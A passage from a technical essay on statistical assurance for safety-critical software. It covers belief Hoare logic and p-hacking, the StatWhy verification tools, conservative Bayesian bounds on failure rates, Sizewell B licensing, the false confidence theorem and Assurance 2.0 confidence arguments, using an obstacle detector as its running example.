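The history allows the logic to reject a common misuse, known as p-hacking. In an example from the paper, a program runs one test on each of two data sets and reports only the lower p-value. Suppose the p-values are 0.03 and 0.20, so the program reports 0.03. For this to be a correct level, the tester must have a belief at level 0.03 in φ₁ or one in φ₂. The logic refutes this as follows:

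1. By the prior belief, the tester considers a world possible in which φ₁ is false and the first data set meets the requirements.
2. A belief in φ₁ at level 0.03 would have to be true in that world too. Since φ₁ is false there and S is true, L must be true, so the history contains only the first test.
3. The tester can observe the history, so it is the same in the actual world. The actual history would therefore contain only the first test.
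4. The same argument for φ₂ gives a history with only the second test.
5. The program ran both tests, which contradicts both cases.

The rule for two tests allows a belief in "φ₁ or φ₂" at level 0.23. For a team that tested two versions of its detector, this supports only the claim that at least one version is good, but the team needs to know that the version it installs is good. Dividing δ between the versions in advance gives that stronger result.

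The precondition for a first test, that nobody has run any test before, is also an assumption that the logic doesn't check. A team that has already tested 68 versions with other programs can write the same precondition as a team that has tested none.

The rule for showing that both alternative hypotheses are true has a weakness that the paper does not discuss. An example in the paper compares drug 1 with drug 2 and, if the p-value is below 0.05, then with drug 3. The proof concludes that drug 1 differs from both, at a level no higher than the smaller p-value. Suppose that drugs 1 and 2 are equally effective, while drug 3 has almost no effect. The first comparison gives a p-value below 0.05 in 5% of trials, and the second almost always gives one below, say, 0.0001. The program then reaches a false conclusion in about 5% of trials and reports a level below 0.0001 each time.

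The rule is correct for the null hypothesis that drug 1 differs from neither drug. The claim that it differs from both is false if either difference is missing, so the null hypothesis for that claim is that at least one is missing, and the larger p-value is the safe level. The same reasoning applies to the braking program, which needs all three of its components to be good. If the team fixes the components and limits beforehand and deploys the program only when all three pass, a bad component can do harm only if it passes its own test, which has a chance of at most the largest δ, 0.01. The total of 0.03 calculated earlier is therefore cautious for this procedure, although the team still needs that total if it computes the bounds from the data.

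BHL's soundness theorem does not rule out such a mistake. It guarantees that every derivable judgment is valid, meaning that if the precondition is true and the program ends, the postcondition is true. The postcondition is a formula about p-values and histories, and the proof for the drugs derives it correctly from the definitions. Relative completeness is the converse guarantee that every valid judgment has a proof, as long as someone can settle the implications between formulas that the proof uses. This condition is needed because the formulas can contain arithmetic, for which no complete proof system exists.

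Neither theorem bounds how often beliefs are false. BHL's model does not assign probabilities to worlds, and a p-value is a probability calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true. Kawamoto and colleagues deliberately leave both the justification of the statistical methods and the question of whether the population meets the methods' requirements outside the logic.

### StatWhy

*StatWhy* (Kawamoto, Kobayashi and Suenaga, 2024) turned the logic into a tool for OCaml programs. The programmer adds a precondition and a postcondition to each test as comments. StatWhy translates the program for Why3, a verification platform, which works out what has to be proved and passes it to automatic solvers.

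In a small example, a program runs a t-test, which checks whether a population's mean differs from a given value. Verification fails at first because the programmer has specified only that the data come from a normal distribution. From the unproved conditions, the programmer can see that the specification must also state that no earlier test has been run and that the mean could lie on either side of the given value. The proof succeeds once these are added.

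StatWhy can also detect when a programmer has chosen the wrong t-test for the stated assumptions, such as a paired test for unpaired data. If a program reports the smaller of two p-values, StatWhy fails to prove that this is the correct p-value, but it can verify that the sum of the two is an upper bound on it. In experiments by Kawamoto and colleagues, verification took about nine seconds for programs with two to ten hypotheses. The slowest case, a comparison of seven groups in 21 pairs, took 16 seconds.

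The tool assumes that the test functions are correct and checks only how the program uses them. It also cannot check whether a stated assumption is true, so a programmer can make the proof succeed by adding "the population is normal" without looking at the data. Kawamoto and colleagues intend these annotations as reminders, since no program can prove a property of an unknown population.

*Why3-py* (Tanaka and Kawamoto, 2026) extends the approach to Python and to meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies. Its main example uses Fisher's method to combine three p-values about the harm of a medicine. The proof fails until the analyst states that the studies are free of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish significant results more often. The program would have run without an error message either way. Why3-py handles calls to statistical libraries such as SciPy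 by assuming that each function meets a written specification.

For the detector, a tool of this kind could require the test script to state that the images are independent draws from P and that no earlier tests were run. That would catch a missing statement but not a false one, such as a claim that the images represent foggy nights correctly. Supporting a certificate based on a Clopper–Pearson bound would take more work, because Kawamoto and colleagues list interval estimation as a future extension.

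### Evidence without a prior

A belief in BHL has a level, but this level depends only on how probable the data are if the null hypothesis is true. Halpern and Pucella (2003), in *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence*, also take into account how probable the data are if the alternative is true. For an observation o and a hypothesis h, the weight of evidence is

w(o, h) = Pr[o if h is true] / (sum of the same probability over all hypotheses).

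Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and it lands heads 20 times in a row. That run has probability 1 if the coin is two-headed and 1/2²⁰ if it is fair, so the evidence gives "two-headed" a weight of about 0.999999. Calculating this weight doesn't require a probability that somebody chose the two-headed coin. Without such weights, a model that assigns no probability to the choice of coin gives only two possible probabilities for heads on the next toss, 1/2 or 1, however many heads have come before.

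Halpern and Pucella treat evidence as a function that turns prior probabilities into posterior ones. The function multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its weight, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The weight is therefore different from the probability that the coin has two heads. If somebody drew the coin from a barrel with a billion fair coins and one two-headed coin, that probability is still only about 0.1% after 20 heads. The logic has formulas for priors, weights and posteriors, and its axioms are sound and complete.

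The same two researchers applied this idea to randomised algorithms in their work on probabilistic algorithmic knowledge. An agent algorithmically knows a claim if the agent's algorithm answers "yes" when asked about it. The answer can be wrong, so algorithmic knowledge doesn't imply truth. In one example, Alice uses Rabin's test to check whether a number n is prime. The test picks a random number below n and calculates with it. If n is prime, the test always answers "yes". If n is composite, at least half of the possible choices reveal this, so the test answers "yes" with probability at most 1/2.

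Like r(f) ≤ 0.001, the claim "n is prime" is either true or false, and only the test is random. Halpern and Pucella call an algorithm (a, b)-reliable if it answers "yes" with probability at least a when the claim is true and at most b when it is false. A "yes" is evidence for the claim with weight at least a/(a + b). Rabin's test has a = 1 and b = 1/2, so a single "yes" has a weight of at least 2/3. If seven independent runs all answer "yes", b falls to 1/128 and the weight is at least 128/129, or about 0.992.

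If the draws of the test images count as the algorithm's random choices, the failure-free test fits this definition, with b = δ = 0.01. The certificate does not supply a, the probability that a good detector passes, and the weight depends heavily on it:

| Failure rate of good detectors | They pass with probability | Weight of a pass, against a detector just above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000023 | 0.90 | 0.989 |
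| 0.0005 | 0.10 | 0.909 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

If "good" means any failure rate up to 0.001, the last row gives the guaranteed weight. A pass with 99% confidence may then favour neither hypothesis, because a detector exactly at the limit is as unlikely to pass as one just above it. For its test to count as strong evidence, a team has to aim for detectors with failure rates well below the limit, or use a test that allows some failures on more images.

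### Belief as the precondition of a proof

The papers on these logics do not discuss aHL. The following analysis applies their definitions to the braking program, but does not appear in any of them. In aHL, the index 0.01 for ten calls depends on the precondition r_w(f) ≤ 0.001. Since nobody can observe r_w(f), it would be convenient to replace this precondition with "the tester believes at level 0.01 that r_w(f) ≤ 0.001".

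Formally, aHL allows such a precondition, even though an aHL formula must be true or false of a single memory and K refers to many worlds. Given the prior belief, the belief formula is true exactly when L is true, and L depends only on the data and the history, which a program can store in variables. The precondition then amounts to "the detector has passed, and this was the only test".

However, it is too weak to be useful. Any detector with a failure rate below 1 can pass by luck, so the only index valid for all such detectors is 1.

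What is missing is a rule that exchanges belief for truth at a cost of δ. It might look like this, where "skip" is the command that does nothing:

⊢δ skip : the tester believes r_w(f) ≤ ε at level δ ⇒ r_w(f) ≤ ε.

This rule is unsound. Nothing random happens during "skip", so if the detector is bad, the postcondition fails with probability 1. The randomness was in the draw of the test data, and BHL's programs start after that draw. A sound rule has to include it:

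⊢δ draw the data; run the test : true ⇒ if the tester now has the belief, then r_w(f) ≤ ε.

As before, the team must fix δ before the draw. The postcondition then matches the formula Θ from the combined program. The total is again δ + Kε = 0.02, with no contribution from the belief operator.

Halpern and Pucella's logic comes closer to the missing rule because it can express the guarantee that δ describes: if r(f) > 0.001, the test answers "yes" with probability at most 0.01. But the logic lets us infer the claim from the test's answer only if the weight of evidence is exactly 1. The weight is 1 if the test never passes a bad detector, which no finite number of test images can ensure.

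The team can keep the belief until the end of the argument instead of exchanging it for truth. Let χ be the claim that ten calls produce a wrong answer with probability at most 0.01. The aHL proof shows that χ follows from r(f) ≤ 0.001. So if χ is false, r(f) is above 0.001, and the detector passes with probability at most 0.01. The failure-free test is therefore also a test of χ with the same p-value, and after a pass the tester has a belief in χ at level 0.01. The index and the level remain separate numbers, as they do when the team keeps δ outside the logic. BHL adds the test history to this argument, so the level depends on every test the team has recorded.

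## Turning confidence into a probability for one system

After the detector passes its test, the tester has a belief at level 0.01, but this level is not the probability that the belief is false. Calculating that probability requires a Bayesian analysis, in which probabilities measure how strongly a person believes something. The assessor assigns prior probabilities to the possible values of r(f), then uses Bayes' theorem to update them with the test result. This works even though r(f) is a constant, because the distribution describes the assessor's uncertainty about it.

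In the earlier mix of 1,000 candidates, the odds that a candidate was good were 1 to 9 before the test. A good candidate passes with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.01, so a pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.01 = 90. They become 10 to 1, which is the 90.9% found earlier. The certificate supplies only one of these inputs, δ = 0.01. To be 99% sure that a candidate is good after it passes, the assessor would have to be about 52% sure before the test.

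### A bound from a single belief

Experts find it hard to state a whole distribution for a failure rate. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, assume only that the assessor is 1−x sure that the failure rate is at most y, and ask how large the chance of failure on the next demand could then be. A demand is an occasion when the system has to act, such as a reactor emergency or, for the detector, a new image.

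The assessor's probability of failure on the next demand is the average of the possible failure rates, weighted by belief. It is largest when each part of the belief sits at the worst rate that the statement allows. The share 1−x belongs to rates up to y, so at worst all of it sits at y. The remaining share x could sit at 1, meaning a system that always fails. The average is then

(1 − x) · y + x · 1 = x + y − xy.

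No smaller bound follows from the statement alone, because an assessor could hold exactly this two-point belief.

With x = 0.01 and y = 0.001, the bound is 0.01099. For one call, the joint bound δ + ε was 0.011, and the slightly sharper version in Eris, δ + (1−δ)ε, was also 0.01099. The Bayesian and Eris figures match because both calculations treat a false claim as certain failure. But δ + ε bounds a joint probability for every r(f), whereas the Bayesian bound applies to one assessor's probability of failure on the next image, given what that assessor knows now, and holds only if the assessor has the stated belief.

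A buyer who knows the mix of 1,000 candidates must therefore use x = 0.091 after a pass, which gives a bound of 0.092. The certified detectors in that mix had an average failure rate of 0.00011. The bound is much higher because it treats every bad detector as one that always fails, although such a detector could not have passed a single test.

### How much confidence a claim takes

Suppose the safety case for a larger system needs a failure probability of at most 0.001 from one component. The assessor can support this figure with a stronger claim held at high confidence, provided that x + y − xy is at most 0.001:

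| Claimed failure rate y | Confidence required |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% |
| 0.0005 | 99.95% |
| 0.0001 | 99.91% |
| 0 (the component never fails) | 99.9% |

Making the claim ten times stronger hardly reduces the confidence required, because the doubt x must itself stay below 0.001. For a target of 0.00001, the assessor would need more than 99.999% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

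The result depends heavily on the assumption that a component worse than y always fails. If the assessor could rule out being wrong by more than a factor of 100, the assumed failure probability for such a component in the third row would be 0.01 instead of 1, and about 91% confidence would be enough. Bloomfield and colleagues mention this kind of limit but consider it harder to defend.

Even without worst-case assumptions, a small probability that the failure rate is high can dominate the average. IEC 61508 divides safety functions into integrity levels, and level 2 covers failure probabilities from 0.001 to 0.01. Bloomfield and colleagues model an assessor who thinks 0.003 is the most likely value and whose uncertainty follows a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail towards high rates. Once this assessor's confidence in level 2 or better falls below about 67%, the average failure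 probability exceeds 0.01 and falls in the next worse level. They also asked 12 safety experts to judge a case study from the nuclear industry. Three gave the system a very high failure rate. The main group was about 90% confident that the system met level 2, but its judgments implied an average failure probability of 0.01, the upper limit of that level.

### The Sizewell B protection system

The licensing of Sizewell B in the early 1990s involved reasoning of this kind without the numbers. The computer-based primary protection system was originally supposed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000, but nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence from its development, testing and code analysis supported this figure with enough confidence (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011, *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*).

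The plant also has a simpler secondary protection system that uses hardware instead of software. A review of the whole plant's safety case found that 0.001 would be enough for the primary system, partly because the secondary system could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the revised figure based on the production process and extensive analysis of the code. Statistical testing supported 0.001 at high confidence, but only after the reactor had its licence.

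Bishop and colleagues recall that, at one stage, the argument seemed to be that people were reasonably confident in 0.0001, so 0.001 was cautious enough to treat as the true value. By the formula, this argument needs at least 99.91% confidence in 0.0001. If "reasonably confident" meant 99%, the assessor's probability that the system fails on the next demand could be as high as 0.0101, ten times the figure used in the plant's safety case. The licensing process never established how confident the assessors were or how confident they had to be.

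British safety regulation requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. A study group set up after the licensing discussed a companion principle, that assessors should be as confident as reasonably practicable in the claimed risk. Regulators had not adopted this principle when Bishop and colleagues wrote, although the nuclear industry's revised principles called for independent checks to build confidence.

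### What failure-free operation adds

The bound becomes far less severe once the system has handled a few demands without failing. Bishop and colleagues start from the same single belief, then apply Bayes' theorem to n representative demands without a failure. A system that always fails would have failed on the first demand, so the assessor can no longer place any belief at a failure rate of 1. They prove that the worst prior still has two points, with probability 1−x at y and x at some rate z. The most damaging z is high enough to cause failures but low enough that a system with that rate could plausibly have survived n demands. For n = 50, it is about 0.02.

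The table gives their bounds on the chance of failure at the next demand, for y = 0.0005:

| Failure-free demands | 90% sure of y | 99% sure of y | 99% sure of y, including 50% for "no faults" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.0105 | 0.0102 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 | 0.00060 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00057 | 0.00032 |
| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00054 | 0.00028 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 | 0.00019 |

The third column falls quickly because the doubt is now multiplied by r·(1−r)^n, the probability that a system survives n demands and then fails. As calculated earlier for a detector that passes its test, this probability is at most about 1/(e(n+1)), so a small doubt x adds only about x/(e(n+1)) to y. After 50 demands, this addition is 0.00007.

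In the Sizewell argument, an assessor who is 99% sure that the failure probability is at most 0.0001 needs only four failure-free demands to bring the bound below 0.001. So the requirement of 99.91% confidence comes almost entirely from the possibility that the system never works. The four demands must be new evidence, because if the assessor's 99% already rests on them, applying Bayes' theorem to them counts them twice.

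More successes never bring the bound below y, because the worst prior gives no probability to any smaller rate. The last column avoids this by including a prior probability that the system has no faults. Each success then raises that probability, which grows from 50% to 62% after 1,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues think experts can justify believing that a system has no faults more easily than believing that it has a tiny failure rate, for example when the system is very simple and formally verified. A comparable argument is hard to imagine for a neural network that has to recognise every obstacle in every kind of weather.

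### Starting from a uniform prior

An assessor with no particular knowledge might give all failure rates between 0 and 1 the same prior density. After n successes and no failures, the density at rate r is (n+1)(1−r)^n, and the probability that r(f) exceeds ε is

(1 − ε)^(n+1).

The exponent is n in the frequentist calculation and n + 1 in the Bayesian one. At the 99% level with ε = 0.001, the exponent must be at least 4,602.9, so the Bayesian calculation requires 4,602 tests and the frequentist one requires 4,603. The uniform prior has the same effect as one additional success.

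The average failure rate under this distribution is 1/(n+2), which is 1/4,604 after 4,602 tests. A threshold set at the largest of 4,603 scores has the same average miss rate, but that average is over possible calibration data, while this one holds the data fixed and averages over the failure rates that the assessor considers possible.

A uniform prior encodes strong assumptions, even though it looks neutral. It makes failure as likely as success on the first demand and gives r(f) ≤ 0.001 a probability of only 0.1%. Yet after a pass, that probability is 99% under the uniform prior and 90.9% for the mix of 1,000 candidates. The mix gives the lower figure because all its bad candidates have failure rates just above 0.001, where the test is least able to detect them. The uniform prior spreads the bad cases over rates up to 1, and the test rules out nearly all of those rates.

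The same prior gives the chance of surviving m more demands as (n+1)/(n+1+m), which is about one half when m equals n. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use this rule to explain why testing alone cannot certify an airliner. Supporting a failure rate of one in a billion hours would take about a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years.

### More than one future demand

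A vehicle owner cares about thousands of images, so the assessor needs the chance of surviving m future demands. A system with failure rate r survives them with probability (1−r)^m, if the demands are independent. This decreases as r rises, so the two-point belief at y and 1 is again the worst case before any testing. The system at 1 never survives, and the chance of survival is at least

(1 − x)(1 − y)^m.

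This bound is sharp, meaning that the two-point belief attains it. An assessor might instead take the bound for one demand and compound it. Since 1 − (x + y − xy) equals (1−x)(1−y), compounding gives

(1 − x)^m (1 − y)^m,

which is never larger than the sharp bound. Compounding is therefore safe, but it charges for the doubt x at every demand, the same mistake as adding δ to every call. For x = 0.01 and y = 0.001, the bounds on the chance of at least one failure are:

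| Future demands m | Sharp bound | Compounded bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.105 |
| 100 | 0.104 | 0.669 |

Estimating survival by compounding, as (1 − average r)^m, gives a valid lower limit, even after testing, because the average of (1−r)^m is never below that value. Bishop and colleagues call this estimate incorrect, and they are right that it is not the worst-case probability. Finding that probability requires a separate search for the worst prior.

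The worst prior depends on how many future demands are considered. The assessor who is 99% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.0005 has seen 50 failure-free demands. For the next demand, the worst prior puts the remaining 1% on a failure rate of about 0.02. For the next 1,000 demands, it puts that 1% on about 0.0035, because a system with this lower rate is more likely to have survived the first 50 and will still almost certainly fail within 1,000. The sharp lower bound on the probability of surviving those 1,000 demands is 60%, while compounding the single-demand bound gives 56%.

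### Conservative Bayesian inference

These calculations are examples of conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies, such as the probability that r(f) lies in each of several intervals. Many priors fit these beliefs, so the method applies Bayes' theorem to all of them and takes the least favourable result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves this problem for any number of intervals, with or without observed failures, when the claim is about surviving m future demands.

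Their results show how much a fully specified prior can hide unsupported assumptions. If the assessor wants a 99.01% chance that the system will survive 46 more demands, 4,602 failure-free tests are enough with a uniform prior. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to failure rates below 0.000001, between 0.000001 and 0.0001, and above 0.0001, the number of tests rises to 46,861. In the worst case, nearly all the belief sits at a failure rate of about 0.00024. A system with that rate has a 98.9% chance of surviving 46 demands, just short of the target, and about a one in three chance of passing 4,602 tests. Most of the assurance from the shorter test therefore came from the uniform shape of the prior, which no evidence supported.

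If the assessor has stated a belief about only one limit y, a single failure reduces the guaranteed chance of survival to 0, and no number of later successes restores it. This happens because the belief in failure rates up to y may rest entirely on the system being perfect, which the failure rules out. Only the doubt is left, and it may all be on failure rates arbitrarily close to 1. To avoid this result, the assessor needs evidence for a belief that the system is very good but not perfect.

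Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that missing detail in the data can make a supposedly conservative answer optimistic. Their example is a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a hazard, but some logs record only that it failed. The missing detail makes no difference until a failure occurs. In one illustrative scenario, the monitor fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. To regain 95% confidence in the monitor's target, an assessor who ignores the type of failure requires roughly 10¹⁰ more correct decisions, while one who takes it into account requires about 10¹³.

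That higher figure assumes a known minimum probability for each type of failure. Without that minimum, no number is enough, because the assessor's beliefs are consistent with good monitors never making the kind of error observed. An assessor who has only the total count can get a conservative result by repeating the analysis for every possible split of that total between the two types and keeping the lowest confidence.

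In the same work, Salako and Muhammad relax the assumption that successive decisions are independent. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, the guaranteed confidence in their example at first rises with failure-free operation but eventually falls towards 0. A very long run without failures may just mean that conditions stayed easy, for instance if the detector saw a million clear-weather images in a row.

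The method can also support strong claims when the prior is strong. Bloomfield and Rushby consider an aircraft system that assessors are 95% sure has no critical faults. In the worst case consistent with that belief, n failure-free demands give at least a 96% chance of completing another 10n without failure, while the uniform prior gives 9%. Nearly all of the 96% comes from the prior, which guarantees 95% before any test. The assessors can also proceed in stages, first seeking assurance for only a few aircraft over a few months, then using that experience to support a longer period. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10,000 hours of initial testing might be enough with this approach. The argument depends on whether the development evidence justifies the 95% confidence.

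### The false confidence theorem

Some statisticians object to giving a fixed quantity a probability, whatever the prior. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, support this objection with an example from spaceflight. Operators track satellites and compute the probability that two of them will collide. When the tracking data are poor, the possible positions spread over a large region, and only a tiny part of that region corresponds to a collision. The computed probability is then low even if the satellites are heading straight for each other.

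If the ratio of the uncertainty in the distance between the satellites to their combined size is 10, the analyst computes at least a 99.5% probability that they are safe, whatever the data show. Ratios above 10 are normal. Balch and colleagues examined a threshold used by a NASA group, which treats a collision probability above 0.00044 as high risk. This threshold identifies 91% of impending head-on collisions at a ratio of 10, 65% at a ratio of 20, and none above about 34.

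They prove that the problem is general. Let θ be the true value of a continuous quantity, and suppose the posterior density is bounded, as it usually is. For any α and p between 0 and 1, there is a set A that does not contain θ such that

Pr over data [ the posterior probability of A is at least 1 − α ] ≥ p.

Some false claim receives a high posterior probability on almost every data set. The proof uses a height η that the posterior density exceeds with probability at most 1−p, and an interval of length α/η around the true value θ. When the density stays below η, the interval has a posterior probability of at most α. The claim that the parameter lies outside the interval is false, but it then has a posterior probability of at least 1−α.

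Balch and colleagues mention only briefly the Bayesian view that it is natural to give an event a probability when we are uncertain about it, whether or not the event is random. From this view, a Bayesian can reply that the theorem concerns a claim chosen to go wrong at one fixed true value, whereas a posterior probability averages over the values that remain possible. If the prior matches how satellites really pass each other, then about 0.5% of all encounters with a computed collision probability of 0.5% end in a collision. Poor data make it harder for the operator to single out the dangerous encounters, but they don't make the satellites safer. The operator should weigh the small probability of a collision against the enormous harm it would cause.

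This reply is convincing only if the prior is sound, and it does not help an operator who must detect a fixed share of real collisions. For such an operator, Balch and colleagues recommend drawing a region of possible positions around each satellite, similar to a confidence interval, and manoeuvring whenever the regions overlap. This limits the rate of missed collisions to a chosen level.

Balch and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem matters more for some claims than for others. An assessor with a uniform prior and 4,602 tests will always be more than 99% sure that r(f) does not lie between 0.00100 and 0.00101, even if it does, but nobody needs that claim. The same assessor is much less likely to be wrongly sure that r(f) is at most 0.001. If r(f) is just above 0.001, the assessor becomes 99% sure of the false claim only if the detector passes all 4,602 tests, which happens about 1%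 of the time. A very optimistic prior removes this protection, because an assessor who is 99.91% sure of the claim before testing holds that belief whether or not it is true.

### Where probabilities belong in an assurance case

A real safety case contains many claims, and most of them have no test data consisting of n independent draws. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 is a method for handling such arguments. They define an assurance case as a structured argument from evidence to a top claim, such as the safety of a system. They first require the argument to be logically sound, which means that the premises of every step together imply its conclusion and that the assessors have examined all credible objections. They assess how probable the claims are only after the argument meets this requirement.

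When an argument needs an explicit failure probability, Bloomfield and Rushby advise writing it into the claims, for example "the system fails on fewer than one demand in a million". Each step then uses a suitable theory to derive one numerical claim from others. An aHL proof fits this advice well, because its index is part of the judgment and the proof rules justify every change to it. Confidence in the truth of the claims is a separate number, kept outside the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, add that the two can be combined, with the claims covering randomness in the world and the separate confidence number covering uncertainty about the evidence.

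The original methods for calculating confidence in a conclusion multiplied the confidences of all premises or added up their doubts. Neither is now recommended for general use, because confidence falls with every additional premise, even one that is a second, independent reason for the same conclusion. The newer method depends on why an argument has several premises. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and a separate code analysis gives 90%. The conclusion is false only if both are wrong. If the two kinds of evidence fail independently, we can multiply the doubts to get 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 99.5% confidence.

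Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by the confidence in the independence assumption. If that confidence is 90%, the result is just under 90%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. Multiplying this way assumes that all the evidence is lost if independence fails. Their alternative for dependent evidence, taking the larger of the two confidences, would keep the 95%.

The braking program needs all three of its certified hypotheses to be true, so here adding the doubts is still the right method. If an assessor is 99% sure of each, the total doubt is at most 0.03. The formula of Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright applies to the program's index of 0.013 as it does to a failure rate, so the assessor's probability that the next run fails is at most

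0.03 + 0.013 − 0.03 × 0.013 ≈ 0.043.

The total doubt also includes doubts that no δ covers, such as whether the test images represent real driving. If the assessor is only 95% sure that they do, the total rises to 0.08 and the bound to 0.092. More failure-free images from the same source would not reduce this added 0.05.
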